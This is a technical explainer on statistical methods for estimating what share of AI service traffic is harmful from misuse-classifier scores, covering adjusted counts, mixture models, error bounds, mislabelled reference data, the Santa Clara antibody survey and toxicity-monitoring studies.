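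The method needs starting assumptions, or priors. By default, it treats all prevalences from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and does the same for all possible sets of bin shares. The prior on bin shares works like adding one labelled request of each class to every bin, which can matter a great deal for a rare class. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 benign reference requests would contain about one that scores above 0.9. With four bins, the prior turns this into two out of 1,004, which raises the estimated share of benign requests that fall in the highest bin from 0.1% to 0.2%. That is almost enough to account for all the traffic in that bin without any harmful requests. With 100,000 benign reference requests, the effect is negligible.

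Igiraneza and colleagues mainly tested the width of the method's 90% intervals and their coverage, the proportion of intervals that contain the true share. In the simulations, they drew scores from two bell curves at varying distances from each other. Half the labelled data were positive, and each setting had 1,010 test sets, with true shares from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. They compared the method with 11 others and computed intervals for most of them with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole estimate on random resamples of the data and takes the spread of the results.

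Precise Quantifier had the narrowest intervals, with sufficient coverage, when the labelled set was more than half the size of the test set and the classifier scored a random positive item above a random negative one at least 86% of the time. Expectation maximisation with the bootstrap had the second-narrowest intervals, and its estimates were about as accurate. On real data, which included HIV antibody resistance and product reviews, Precise Quantifier again had the narrowest intervals, except on two review data sets where the test set was four times the size of the labelled one. Expectation maximisation had smaller errors on most of the real data sets.

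A company's situation is closer to those two exceptions. With 3,000 labelled requests and a million current ones, its ratio of labelled to current requests is 0.003, while the lowest ratio in the tests was 0.25. The tests therefore give no reason to expect this method to produce narrower intervals for AI traffic. The method still accounts for uncertainty about both densities without a separate procedure, although the bootstrap also accounts for it if the company resamples both the reference data and the traffic.

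### How the methods compare in tests

Schumacher and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 24 methods on 40 data sets. They varied the share of positives from 5% to 90% in the training data and from 0% to 90% in the test data, and drew ten samples for each combination of shares and sample sizes. The two-class experiments came to almost 2.8 million runs. Every method that needed a classifier used logistic regression.

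González and colleagues tested six methods on Amazon reviews, with 5,000 reviews for training and 500 in each test sample. The table gives average errors in percentage points. Schumacher and colleagues add up the errors for both classes, so their figures are halved to make them comparable. The last column covers cases where the share of positives differs by about 50 points between training and test data.

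| Method | Schumacher and colleagues | González and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 26.5 | 16.7 |
| Adjusted count, default threshold | 13.9 | 8.8 |
| Median sweep | 5.3 | not tested |
| DyS | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Expectation maximisation | 6.7 | 2.7 |

Both studies show that using the whole distribution gives a large gain over the raw count and over the adjusted count at the default threshold, but not that it is always better than using thresholds well. In the larger study, the median sweep, which combines adjusted counts from many thresholds, did slightly better on average than DyS. A method by Friedman had the lowest average error, 5.1 points, and it splits the scores at a single threshold, the share of positives in the training data. Common classes dominate these averages, and an error of five points is 25 times the prevalence in the running example.

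Schumacher and colleagues tested a version of HDy that matched the classifier's yes-or-no labels instead of its scores. With two classes, that leaves only two bins, and fitting two bins gives the adjusted count, clipped to between 0 and 1. The high average error they report for HDy, 11.2 points, is therefore weak evidence of how it performs with a full histogram.

Expectation maximisation has done better elsewhere. González and colleagues report that it came first in the 2022 LeQua competition, a public challenge in estimating class shares that ran again in 2024. Igiraneza and colleagues used one binary task from 2022 and two from 2024, each with 6,000 samples of 250 items and shares across the whole range. Their own method had the narrowest intervals with sufficient coverage on all three tasks, but expectation maximisation had smaller errors. Expectation maximisation's weaker results in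 the larger study may be due to poorer calibration, since Zhang and colleagues credit its best results to versions with an extra calibration step.

Researchers also disagree about whether a better classifier helps. Forman argued that an imperfect one is often enough, because the correction accounts for its errors. Tasche's variance formula implies that better separation between the classes makes the maximum-likelihood estimate more precise, at least in large samples. Schumacher and colleagues tuned their classifiers on 24 of the data sets and found that this didn't improve the best methods and made some of them worse. Igiraneza and colleagues found that errors and intervals both shrank as the classifier improved. The last two results are compatible, because tuning usually changes a classifier only a little, whereas the classifiers in Igiraneza and colleagues' simulations ranged from barely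 better than chance to ranking 96% of pairs correctly. For rare harmful requests, the most important improvement is a lower false positive rate at high scores, which hardly changes an overall measure of accuracy.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Moreo and colleagues replace the bins with smooth curves. Their method places a small bump at the score of each labelled item, then adds up the bumps in each class to get that class's density. Earlier methods of this kind used bell-shaped bumps, which extend past the ends of the scale. An item with a score of 0.99, for example, adds some density above 1, where no score is possible. The new version stretches the scale near its ends to prevent this. This should suit misuse classifiers, whose scores for benign requests are mostly close to 0.

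On 42 data sets with between 2 and 100 classes, the new method had an average rank of 1.9 among six methods, where 1 is best. The earlier bell-shaped version averaged 2.2, expectation maximisation 2.5 and the adjusted count 4.1. The difference between the new method and the bell-shaped version was not statistically significant.

Moreo and colleagues also tested 95% intervals from a Bayesian form of the method. The proportion of intervals that contained the true share differed from 95% by about 8 percentage points on average, and by about 3 after an adjustment based on held-out data. For intervals from bootstrapping the raw count, the difference was 39 points, because resampling measures an estimate's random variation but not its bias.

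Zhang and colleagues' method needs less calibration than expectation maximisation. It starts with the predictions the classifier is most confident about and computes the class shares among them. It then goes through the remaining items in order of confidence, adjusts each item's probabilities for the shares found so far, and adds the item to the count for its most likely class. It consistently beat expectation maximisation in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of small images.

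Assigning each request to its most likely class and counting the results is risky when one class is very rare. In the running example, requests that score above 0.9 are more likely harmful than benign only if the prevalence is above about 0.17%. If the method's running estimate fell just below that level, its final count would drop from 2,198 harmful requests to none. Both image sets have ten classes, so the tests provide little evidence about how well the method works for a class that makes up 0.2% of the data.

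Smirnov and Schlembach's method, in the *Proceedings of the 5th International Workshop on Learning to Quantify* (Bunse, González and colleagues, 2025), lists the plausible classes for each item and then divides the item among them. They compared it only with averaging the classifier's probabilities, on three small data sets. Averaging was the worst of the six methods in Moreo and colleagues' ranking, so beating it is weak evidence that the method works well.

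### How the tests create a change in prevalence

To test any of these methods, researchers need many samples with different known class shares, which they usually make by resampling. They set aside part of a labelled data set, choose a target share of positives, such as 10%, and randomly draw positives and negatives in that proportion. They then hide the labels, run the method and compare its estimate with the target. Forman introduced this procedure in 2005, and González and colleagues write that most evaluations since have been based on it.

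Positives drawn at random from the same pool have the same score density whatever the target share, apart from chance variation, and so do negatives, so this procedure guarantees that the fixed-density assumption holds. Schumacher and colleagues, Moreo and colleagues, and Smirnov and Schlembach all tested their methods on samples drawn this way, as did Igiraneza and colleagues outside the LeQua data. The errors and coverage figures in these studies therefore measure how well a method works when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds or how large the errors are when it fails.

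Some researchers have also objected that the procedure produces implausible changes, such as a class that goes from 10% of the training data to 90% of the test data. The main alternative is to train on an early period of dated data and test on later periods, so that both the shares and the densities change as they did in reality. González and colleagues explain that few studies do this because suitable data sets are rare and expensive to make, often contain too few periods for firm conclusions, and may show little change in the shares between periods.

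A few methods are designed for other kinds of change. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) adapts distribution matching to networks in which the mix of items differs between the labelled and the new data. Its example is an opinion survey whose labelled answers come from a different part of the population. The density of each class can change in that case, but the relation between an item's features and its class has to stay the same.

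A company that keeps dated, labelled requests can run the more realistic test on its own classifier. It could estimate both densities from requests labelled in January, use them to estimate the harmful share of a labelled sample from June, and compare the result with the labels. The June sample would need to include enough harmful requests. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the company would have to label about 50,000 random requests to find 100 harmful ones.

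## Precision when harmful requests are rare

If the score densities for harmful and harmless requests stay fixed, the adjusted count and the methods that fit the whole distribution give the right answer with unlimited data. With the limited data a real company has, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can be as large as the prevalence when only 0.2% of requests are harmful. Logging more traffic barely reduces the error in the final estimate, because most of it comes from the much smaller set of labelled requests.

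### Where the error comes from

Let q be the flagged share, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. The adjusted count is then (q − F) / (T − F). The company measures q on N requests from its traffic, F on B benign reference requests and T on H harmful ones. A share s measured on n independent items has variance s(1 − s)/n. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the random error.

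An error in q changes the estimate by 1/(T − F) times as much. If F is too high, the estimate is too low by (1 − θ)/(T − F) times the error. If T is too high, the estimate is too low by θ/(T − F) times the error. Since the three samples are separate, their errors are independent and the variances add up:

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/N + (1 − θ)²F(1 − F)/B + θ²T(1 − T)/H] / (T − F)²

The first term comes from the traffic and the other two from the reference data. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.9, T is 60%, F is 0.1% and q is 0.2198%. The table shows how much each source contributes.

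| Source of error | Sample | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 1,000,000 requests | 0.008 |
| False positive rate | 100,000 benign requests | 0.017 |
| False positive rate | 10,000 benign requests | 0.053 |
| True positive rate | 1,000 harmful requests | 0.005 |
| True positive rate | 100 harmful requests | 0.016 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If the company knew both error rates exactly, a million requests would give an estimate of 0.20% ± 0.015 percentage points. If it instead estimated the error rates from 10,000 benign and 1,000 harmful reference requests, the interval would run from about 0.1% to 0.3%. Uncertainty in the false positive rate would then account for 97% of the variance, so logging a billion requests instead of a million would lower the total standard error only from 0.0535 to 0.0529 percentage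 points.

The estimate is imprecise because there are so few false positives to count. Among 10,000 benign requests, the company expects ten false positives, but about 15% of the time it will find either five or fewer, or 15 or more. Finding five would give an estimate of 0.28% for the share of harmful requests, and finding 15 would give 0.12%. Among 1,000 benign requests, it expects only one false positive. Finding none would give an estimate of 0.37%, finding two would give 0.03%, and finding three would make the estimate negative.

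The variance formula is also unreliable for such small counts. If the company found no false positives among 1,000 requests, the formula would treat F as known to be exactly zero, even though the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, which is more than the whole flagged share.

A company that logs all its traffic can subtract a small amount from the first term. Igiraneza and colleagues distinguish the prevalence in the population a sample comes from and the share present in the sample itself. If the company only wants to know what share of these particular million requests was harmful, the standard error from the traffic is 0.0064 points instead of 0.0078.

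Requests are not independent, which is a more serious complication. One customer's software may send hundreds of nearly identical requests, and if one is a false positive, the others probably are too. If false positives came in groups of five, the standard error from 10,000 benign requests would rise from 0.053 to 0.118 percentage points, and the 95% interval would include zero.

### Why the false positive rate matters most

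The formula multiplies the error in the false positive rate F by 1 − θ and the error in the true positive rate T by θ. When the prevalence θ is 0.2%, an error in F therefore has 499 times the effect of an equal error in T. If the company measured F as 0.15% instead of 0.1%, its estimate would fall from 0.20% to 0.12%. If it measured T as 50% instead of 60%, an error 200 times as large, the estimate would rise only to 0.24%.

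This is also why a threshold of 0.9 does better than 0.5, even though it catches fewer harmful requests. With 10,000 benign reference requests, the standard error from the false positive rate is 0.053 points at 0.9 and 0.118 points at 0.5.

The number of labels needed grows quickly as harmful requests become rarer. To keep the standard error due to F to a tenth of the prevalence, the company needs about 70,000 benign reference requests at a prevalence of 0.2%. At 0.02%, with the same classifier and threshold, it needs about seven million.

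A company that can label this many requests may not need the classifier. If reviewers labelled 100,000 random requests from current traffic without error, counting the harmful ones would give a standard error of 0.014 points. An adjusted count that used the benign requests in that sample to measure F, plus 1,000 harmful requests from elsewhere and a million unlabelled ones, would have a standard error of 0.019 points. The adjusted count saves work only if the company can reuse the labels for later traffic, which requires the densities to stay fixed. Labelling more of the high-scoring requests can also reduce the work.

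### The limit for any estimator

Better use of the scores can't remove all of the error. The Cramér–Rao bound is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator, meaning one whose errors average out to zero. Tasche derived it for prevalence estimation with known class densities. If p is the probability that a request in current traffic is harmful, given its score, then

variance ≥ θ²(1 − θ)² / (N × variance of p).

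The better the classifier separates the classes, the more p varies between requests and the lower the limit. With perfect separation, p is always 0 or 1 and the limit is θ(1 − θ)/N, the variance of a count by reviewers who never make mistakes. If the scores carry no information, p equals θ for every request, so the variance of p is zero and the limit is infinite.

With the four bins of the running example and a million requests, the lowest possible standard error is 0.0077 points. The adjusted count at a threshold of 0.9 has a standard error of 0.0078 points, so even the best method could hardly improve on it. If the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly, the limit would fall to 0.0045 points. A million scored requests can therefore give about the same precision as 340,000 perfectly labelled ones.

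Tasche also calculated the limit for scores that follow two bell curves, in a sample of 100 items of which 20% are positive. When the classifier ranked a random positive above a random negative 50.3% of the time, barely better than chance, the standard error was 1,000 percentage points. It fell to 10 points at 76%, 5.7 at 92% and 4.1 at 99.98%, so most of the gain comes from turning a very poor classifier into a fair one. Matching the average score instead of using maximum likelihood gave a standard error of 6.4 points at 92%, and the method's disadvantage was larger when one class was much rarer than the other.

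These calculations assume unlimited reference data, which Tasche calls a severe restriction. With 10,000 benign and 1,000 harmful reference requests, the standard error in the running example is about seven times the limit these calculations give. The Bayesian binned model includes this uncertainty in its interval, but it can't make up for having too few labeled reference requests.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

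*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020), a survey from early in the coronavirus pandemic, ran into the same difficulty. The researchers recruited 3,330 people through Facebook advertisements and tested them for antibodies. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. Weighting the sample to match the county by zip code, sex and race raised this to 2.8%. After correcting for test errors under three sets of assumptions, the researchers estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had antibodies. This was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases and implied that the virus killed only 0.12–0.2% of the people it infected.

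The correction relied on very few negative samples. The test's manufacturer had found two false positives among 371 samples from before the pandemic, and the researchers found none among another 30. The combined false positive rate was 2 in 401, or 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 1.7%. At 1.7%, the test would give about 57 positives among 3,330 people with no antibodies, more than the 50 positives in the survey.

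Bendavid and colleagues warned that with a false positive rate above 2.1%, their estimate would fall below 1% and its interval would include zero. But the interval they reported was too narrow for their data. Using the combined data on test errors, they estimated 2.75% ± 0.74 points, while the variance formula above gives ±0.8 points from uncertainty in the false positive rate alone.

The true positive rate mattered much less. The preprint gives a combined rate of 80.3%, but its counts, 103 positives among 122 infected people, come to 84.4%. Without the weighting, using 84.4% instead lowers the estimate only from 1.26% to 1.19%.

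Statisticians soon criticised the intervals. In *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*, a column in *Chance*, Andrew Gelman also questions the weighting, because the county has 58 zip codes and the survey had only 50 positive tests. People who thought they had been exposed may have been keener to take part, and correcting for test errors can't remove that bias.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the unweighted counts. Their model treats the infection rate and both error rates as unknown. It starts by giving equal weight to every value between 0 and 1, then uses the survey and test data to work out which combinations are plausible. The 95% interval for the infection rate was 0% to 1.8%. A later version, Gelman and Vehtari's *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (2022, updated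 March 2026), gives 0.09% to 1.84%. In a county of 1.94 million people, the later interval implies about 2 to 37 times as many infections as the 956 confirmed cases.

On 27 April 2020, the survey team released a revised report with 13 sets of negative samples instead of two. The 13 sets contained 16 false positives among 3,324 samples, again about 0.5%. Gelman's *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) combined the sets and got an interval of 0.7% to 1.9% for the infection rate. Having eight times as many negative samples raised the lower end well above zero, although the survey itself had not changed.

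Combining the studies' results assumes that the test had the same false positive rate in every study, but the data are inconsistent with this. Seven of the studies found no false positives in 2,412 samples, while four small ones found 11 in 341, or 3.2%. Gelman and Carpenter therefore fitted a second model in which the error rates vary between studies. The table compares the results.

| Samples known to be negative | Assumption about error rates | 95% interval for infection rate |
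|---|---|---|
| 401 | Same in every study | 0–1.8% |
| 3,324 | Same in every study | 0.7–1.9% |
| 3,324 | Can vary widely between studies | 0–16% |
| 3,324 | Vary only moderately | 0.1–2.1% |

The upper limit of 16% comes from uncertainty about the true positive rate. Only three studies had measured that rate, so under the model with wide variation, the test could have caught as few as 6.5% of infections in Santa Clara. The false positive rate determines whether an estimate can rule out zero, but a very uncertain true positive rate can leave the estimate with almost no upper limit.

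The same problem can arise when a company pools labelled requests from several months or customer groups. If the false positive rate differs between them, 10,000 benign requests from three groups give a less accurate estimate of the rate in a fourth than the variance formula implies.

The survey was weak evidence that infections were 50 times as common as confirmed cases, but the reanalysis did not show that this original estimate was wrong.

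### When the classifier flags nothing

More reference data can narrow an interval only if the classifier's output contains some information about which requests are harmful. In *Catching One in Five*, an automated quality gate for a food-ordering agent passed all 100 simulated conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

If the gate never flags defects of this kind, T and F are both zero and the adjusted count is 0/0. Any prevalence would then produce the same result, so no correction could recover the true rate.

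A result of no flags is more informative when a separate test has established the gate's true positive rate. With no flags in 100 conversations, the study's upper limit on the flagged share is 3.7%. If the gate were known to catch 20% of defective conversations, up to about 18% of conversations could be defective. But the gate caught none of the 23 defects in this batch, so there was no basis for assuming a 20% catch rate.

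The cause was in the software around the judge, a language model that scored each conversation. This software included a gate that ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none of them. The gate's decisions therefore could not support an estimate, though the judge's notes might have, using the notes' own error rates. A company whose misuse classifier flags nothing should send known harmful requests through the whole system and check that the flags reach its logs.

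### Mislabelled reference data

So far the labels in the reference data have been correct. Suppose instead that a share ε of the "benign" reference requests are actually harmful, and that they score like other harmful requests. The measured false positive rate is then F + ε(T − F), and the adjusted count becomes

(θ − ε) / (1 − ε).

For small ε, this is almost exactly the prevalence minus the share of mislabelled requests. In the running example, if 10 of the 10,000 requests labelled benign were actually harmful, the estimate would halve to 0.1%. Twenty would reduce it to zero, and 30 would make it negative.

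Comparing thresholds does not reveal this error, because the formula gives the same wrong estimate at every threshold. The contaminated benign density is a mixture of b and h, so the traffic still fits a mixture of the two reference densities exactly, but with a smaller weight on h. Collecting more reference data with the same share of mistakes would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

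The simplest way to make this mistake is to treat a random sample of traffic as benign because nearly all traffic is. The sample then contains the same share of harmful requests as the traffic, so ε equals θ and the estimate is zero whatever the true prevalence. The Santa Clara data may have had a milder version of this problem. Three of the 13 sets of negative samples dated from the pandemic, so some of the donors may have had undiagnosed infections.

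Careful reading reduces the error but does not remove it. In *Catching One in Five*, two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations and agreed on 90% of them. One reported 15 defects and the other nine, with eight in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one annotator had missed, so the annotator who reported nine missed at least six of the 15 real defects. If reviewers missed 40% of the harmful requests in a random sample of traffic, they would estimate a prevalence of 0.2% as 0.12%.

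Mistakes in the harmful reference set affect the estimate much less than mistakes in the benign set. If 10% of the requests in the harmful set are actually benign, T falls from 60% to about 54% and the estimate rises from 0.20% to 0.22%. If 10% of the requests in the benign set were actually harmful, the estimate would be about −11%.

The most damaging labelling mistakes take little work to find. If 20 of the 10,000 benign reference requests are really harmful, about 12 of them score above 0.9, along with ten genuine false positives. Rereading those 22 requests would be enough to correct the false positive rate at that threshold. The reviewers should not see the scores, and the company should mix in some low-scoring requests, because people who know that the classifier flagged a request may be quicker to call it harmful. If the reviewers wrongly relabelled three of the ten genuine false positives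 as harmful, the estimate would rise to 0.25%.

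## Whether the score densities stay fixed without an attacker

Larger and cleaner reference data reduce the errors described so far, but they do not help if the benign or harmful density changes after the company has measured it. Ordinary traffic changes all the time, even when nobody is trying to get past the classifier. The main alternative to assuming fixed densities is to assume a fixed calibration curve, and the two assumptions can give very different estimates from the same scores.

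### The rival assumption

If the calibration curve is the same in current traffic as in an earlier period, the company can use it to look up the probability p that each current request is harmful, given its score, and average these probabilities. This calibrated average does not use the two densities.

The curve p = θh / (θh + (1 − θ)b) depends on both the densities and the prevalence. If b and h stay fixed while θ rises, p rises at every score that both classes can receive. So when the prevalence changes, the densities and the curve cannot both stay fixed unless the classifier separates the classes perfectly.

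In the running example, with a prevalence of 0.2%, the values of p in the four bins are 0.01%, 0.5%, 5.3% and 54.6%. If the number of harmful requests then doubles to 4,000 in a million while both densities stay the same, the number scoring above 0.9 rises from 2,198 to 3,396. A method that assumes fixed densities gives the correct answer, 0.40%, but the calibrated average is only 0.27%. If harmful requests stopped altogether, the calibrated average would still be 0.13%, and a company using it to test a new safeguard would conclude that two thirds of the misuse remained.

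The same rise in scores could instead have come from a change in the mix of requests that gave more of them high scores but left the share of harmful requests at each score unchanged. In that case 0.27% would be right and 0.40% would be about 50% too high. Wu and Resnick describe how, in general, assuming fixed densities amplifies a change in scores, while assuming a fixed curve dampens it. The calibrated average also has to stay within the curve's range, so here it cannot exceed 54.6%.

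No amount of unlabelled traffic can distinguish these two explanations, because they predict exactly the same scores. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) calls the problem ill-posed unless the researcher assumes that something stays the same. It also examines a broader assumption that includes both explanations as special cases, and finds it too weak to determine the class shares. A poor fit can be evidence against fixed densities, as when two thresholds give different estimates, but a fixed curve is compatible with any distribution of scores.

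Recalibrating the classifier for current traffic without new labels is no easier than estimating the prevalence of harmful requests. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proved that a perfect method for either task could be used to do the other perfectly.

### Which way the causes run

Since the scores cannot show whether the densities stay fixed, researchers usually decide by asking whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Wu and Resnick illustrate the first case with product reviews. A customer first forms an opinion of the product, and that opinion shapes the words of the review. If more customers like the product, there will be more favourable reviews, but favourable reviews will read as they did before, so the score densities stay fixed.

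Whether other shoppers find a review helpful depends on its text. If customers start writing longer reviews, a larger share of reviews may be helpful, but a given text is as likely to be helpful as before. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the mix of items changes but the probability of each class, given an item's features, stays the same.

Researchers debated this distinction in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2005. Many compared classifiers using ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and assumed that these curves stay the same when the class shares change. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, objected that this assumption is unreasonable when the features cause the class, or when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies can change at different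 rates.

Their example of the first situation was a golfer who plays only on pleasant days with no other commitments. Suppose half of all days are pleasant and the golfer is free on half of all days, whatever the weather. A classifier that knows only the weather predicts golf on every pleasant day. The golfer plays on 25% of days, and a third of the other days are pleasant, so the false positive rate is 33%. If 80% of days become pleasant, the golfer plays on 40% of days and the false positive rate rises to 67%. An adjusted count that uses the old rate gives (0.8 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 70%. The calibrated average gives the right answer, 40%, because the golfer still plays on half of the pleasant days.

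Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the objection applies mainly to problems of this type. In others, the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. When heating elements age in a factory that makes fluorescent tubes, more tubes are defective, but the defective tubes look the same as before.

They conceded that subclasses can cause problems even then. In their example of mobile-phone fraud, fraudsters produce the calling patterns that a classifier looks for. There may be several kinds of fraudster and legitimate customer. If one kind grows faster than the rest, the true and false positive rates can change even if nobody changes their behaviour.

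### Whether purpose or text makes a request harmful

A harmful request can fit either causal pattern, depending on how the policy defines harm. A toxicology student and a would-be poisoner could ask, in identical words, how a common pesticide blocks the enzyme that nerve agents also attack. If the policy defines harm by the sender's purpose, the purpose comes first and shapes the text, as an opinion shapes a review. If the policy bans the question whoever asks it, the text alone determines the class.

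Neither assumption works well for this question. Suppose that in exam season, students send 1,000 extra questions of this kind, all scoring above 0.9, in place of requests that score close to zero. An adjusted count at that threshold rises from 0.20% to 0.37%, and the calibrated average rises to 0.25%. Under the policy about purpose, the true prevalence is still 0.20%, so both estimates are too high. The benign density has changed because more benign requests now have high scores. The calibration curve has changed too, because only 37.5% of the requests that score above 0.9 are now harmful, down from 54.6%. Under the policy that bans the question, all 1,000 extra requests are harmful and the true prevalence is 0.30%, which is between the two estimates.

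The reviewers who label the reference data usually see a request and perhaps the rest of the conversation, but not the purpose behind it, so they would give the student and the poisoner the same label. In practice, a company with a policy about purpose therefore estimates the share of requests that its reviewers would call harmful based on the text.

AI misuse has both causal directions, because the sender's aim shapes the text and the text determines the label. Fixed densities are more plausible when harmful requests look unlike anything benign users send. A fraud group's templates are an example, since an increase in those requests adds more of the same text. For dual-use questions, a fixed calibration curve is more plausible, because a change in who is asking can add both benign and harmful requests at the same scores.

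### Why a fixed calibration curve is fragile

The calibration curve can change even when the text fully determines the class, because many different texts receive the same score. Suppose that two kinds of request score 0.95. One kind asks for attacks on a named target, and reviewers call 90% of these harmful. The other asks for scripts to test a company's own network, and reviewers call 10% of these harmful. If the two kinds are equally common, half of the requests with this score are harmful. If network testing grows to three quarters of the requests with this score, the harmful share falls to 30%, although reviewers would still give each text the same label.

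Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proved that when the relation between text and class is fixed, the relation between score and class stays fixed under every change in the mix of texts only if the score keeps all the information in the text about the class. Few classifiers could meet this condition. He also tested a simple correction that resembles the adjusted count but assumes that the probability of being positive stays fixed among flagged items and among unflagged items. In an example with two bell curves, this correction missed the true share even though the relation between the features and the class had not changed.

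The assumption of fixed densities does not have this weakness. The classifier always gives the same text the same score, so if the distribution of harmful texts stays the same, the distribution of their scores does too. This is a practical advantage of the mixture method, but it does not make the method's assumption about the texts more likely to be true.

### What the wrong assumption costs in simulations

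Wu and Resnick used simulated data with known answers to measure the error that comes from assuming the wrong quantity stays fixed. In each of four cases, they generated a base set of 20,000 scored items and a target set of another 20,000. From base to target, they either kept both score densities fixed and changed the share of positives, or kept the calibration curve fixed and changed the distribution of scores. They tested each kind of change with a strong classifier and a weak one.

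To learn about the base set, they labelled up to 2,000 items, with at most 200 from each tenth of the score range. They then estimated the share of positives in the target set under each assumption, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times with different labelled samples.

| What stayed fixed | Classifier | True share in base set | True share in target set | Mixture of fixed densities | Calibrated average |
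|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densities | Strong | 20% | 60% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Densities | Weak | 20% | 60% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even a weak classifier gave a good estimate under the right assumption, but the wrong assumption led to errors of 36 and 65 percentage points. In the last row, the chance of being positive rose only from about 27% at a score of 0 to 38% at a score of 1, so positives and negatives had almost the same score density. Scores in the target set were much higher, and only a mixture made up almost entirely of positives came close to matching them. In the second row, the estimate was too low because a weak classifier's calibration curve is nearly flat. The calibrated average stayed close to the base share of 20% while the true share tripled.

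The 95% interval ran from 91.8% to 100% for the estimate of 98.0% and from 22.6% to 25.7% for the estimate of 23.9%. These intervals account for chance variation in the labelled sample but not for error from choosing the wrong assumption.

With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption caused errors of only about 3 and 7 points, which Wu and Resnick take as a reason to invest in better classifiers. A strong classifier helps less when the class is rare. The classifier in the running example ranks a random harmful request above a random benign one about 97% of the time, counting ties as half. The two assumptions still gave estimates of 0.40% and 0.27% when misuse doubled, because almost half of the requests that score above 0.9 are benign.

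### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick then applied both methods to real comments on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. They collected comments on 15,564 news stories from 2022 and took the same number from each platform for every story, so that a controversial story could not weigh more heavily on one platform than another. The classifier was Perspective API, a toxicity model from Google's Jigsaw unit. The reference data were about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Five crowd workers labelled each of these comments, and the majority decided whether it was toxic.

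The main estimates of toxic content for 2022 were 12.9% on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter/X and 7.8% on Reddit. Towards the end of the year, however, Twitter/X appeared less toxic than Reddit under the assumption of fixed densities, but more toxic under the assumption of fixed calibration curves. The choice of assumption made far more difference than sampling error.

The curves also differed between platforms. A YouTube comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a comment with the same score on the other two platforms, so using a single curve for all three would have biased the comparison. A company with several products could introduce the same bias by using one curve for all of them.

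In May 2022, Wu and Resnick detected a change in the classifier, which began to give many comments much lower scores. They fitted a separate calibration curve for each version, using the same labelled comments. The estimates that assumed fixed densities still fell sharply when the classifier changed. The calibrated averages moved only slightly, up on Reddit and YouTube and down on Twitter/X. Since a sudden and lasting change in how people wrote was unlikely, they concluded that a fixed calibration curve probably suits toxicity better than fixed densities.

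The causal argument supports them, because readers decide what is toxic. But the smooth estimates are weaker evidence than they seem. A calibrated average dampens every change in scores, so it would be smooth even if it missed real changes in toxicity. With a useless classifier, it would equal the 2021 share in every week of 2022. The researchers had no labels from 2022 to compare with either set of estimates.

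They also suggest running both methods with two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which the classifiers agree. That check has a similar limit. In the second row of the simulation, two weak classifiers would have agreed on an estimate near 20%, which was 40 points too low.

### Experiments with different kinds of change

Most tests of these methods change only the class shares. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that the literature had not yet discussed quantification for monitoring online content, though Wu and Resnick's study comes close. González and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments with other kinds of change, in which the task was to estimate the share of favourable Amazon reviews.

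The experiments changed the share of favourable reviews, the mix of books and electronics, or both. The table gives average errors in percentage points for methods trained on data in which half of the reviews were favourable. The method in the last column averages the classifier's own probabilities and relies on a fixed relation between text and class.

| Change between training and test data | Adjusted count | DyS | Expectation maximisation | Averaged probabilities |
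|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Favourable share rises to 75% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| Reviews switch from all electronics to all books | 14.7 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 6.5 |
| Share rises to 75% and books gain 50 points | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| Share rises to 75% and reviews switch to all books | 22.5 | 18.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |

Expectation maximisation was the best method when only the share changed, but the worst of these four when the data switched completely from electronics reviews to book reviews. The switch alone produced an average error of 20 points, even though the true share stayed at 50%. Book reviewers praise and complain in different words from electronics reviewers, so both score densities changed.

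Averaging probabilities did best in that row, but the row favors it because the method tends to stay near the share in the training data, which happened to be correct. When the share also changed and the product mix moved only part of the way, the methods that assume fixed densities had errors of about 3 to 4 points, compared with 11 for averaging. Both kinds of change are likely to occur at once in AI traffic. A mixture estimate can still be usable after a moderate change in the mix of topics when the classes are common, but no method was usable after a complete switch.

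*Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* gives an example of a fit that fails. The labelled data come from three clusters in a network, each dominated by one class. The new data come from a single cluster with an unusual number of members from the other two classes. The classifier gives these members uncertain scores, though it scored their classes confidently in the labelled data. The best fit then assigns every item to the dominant class.

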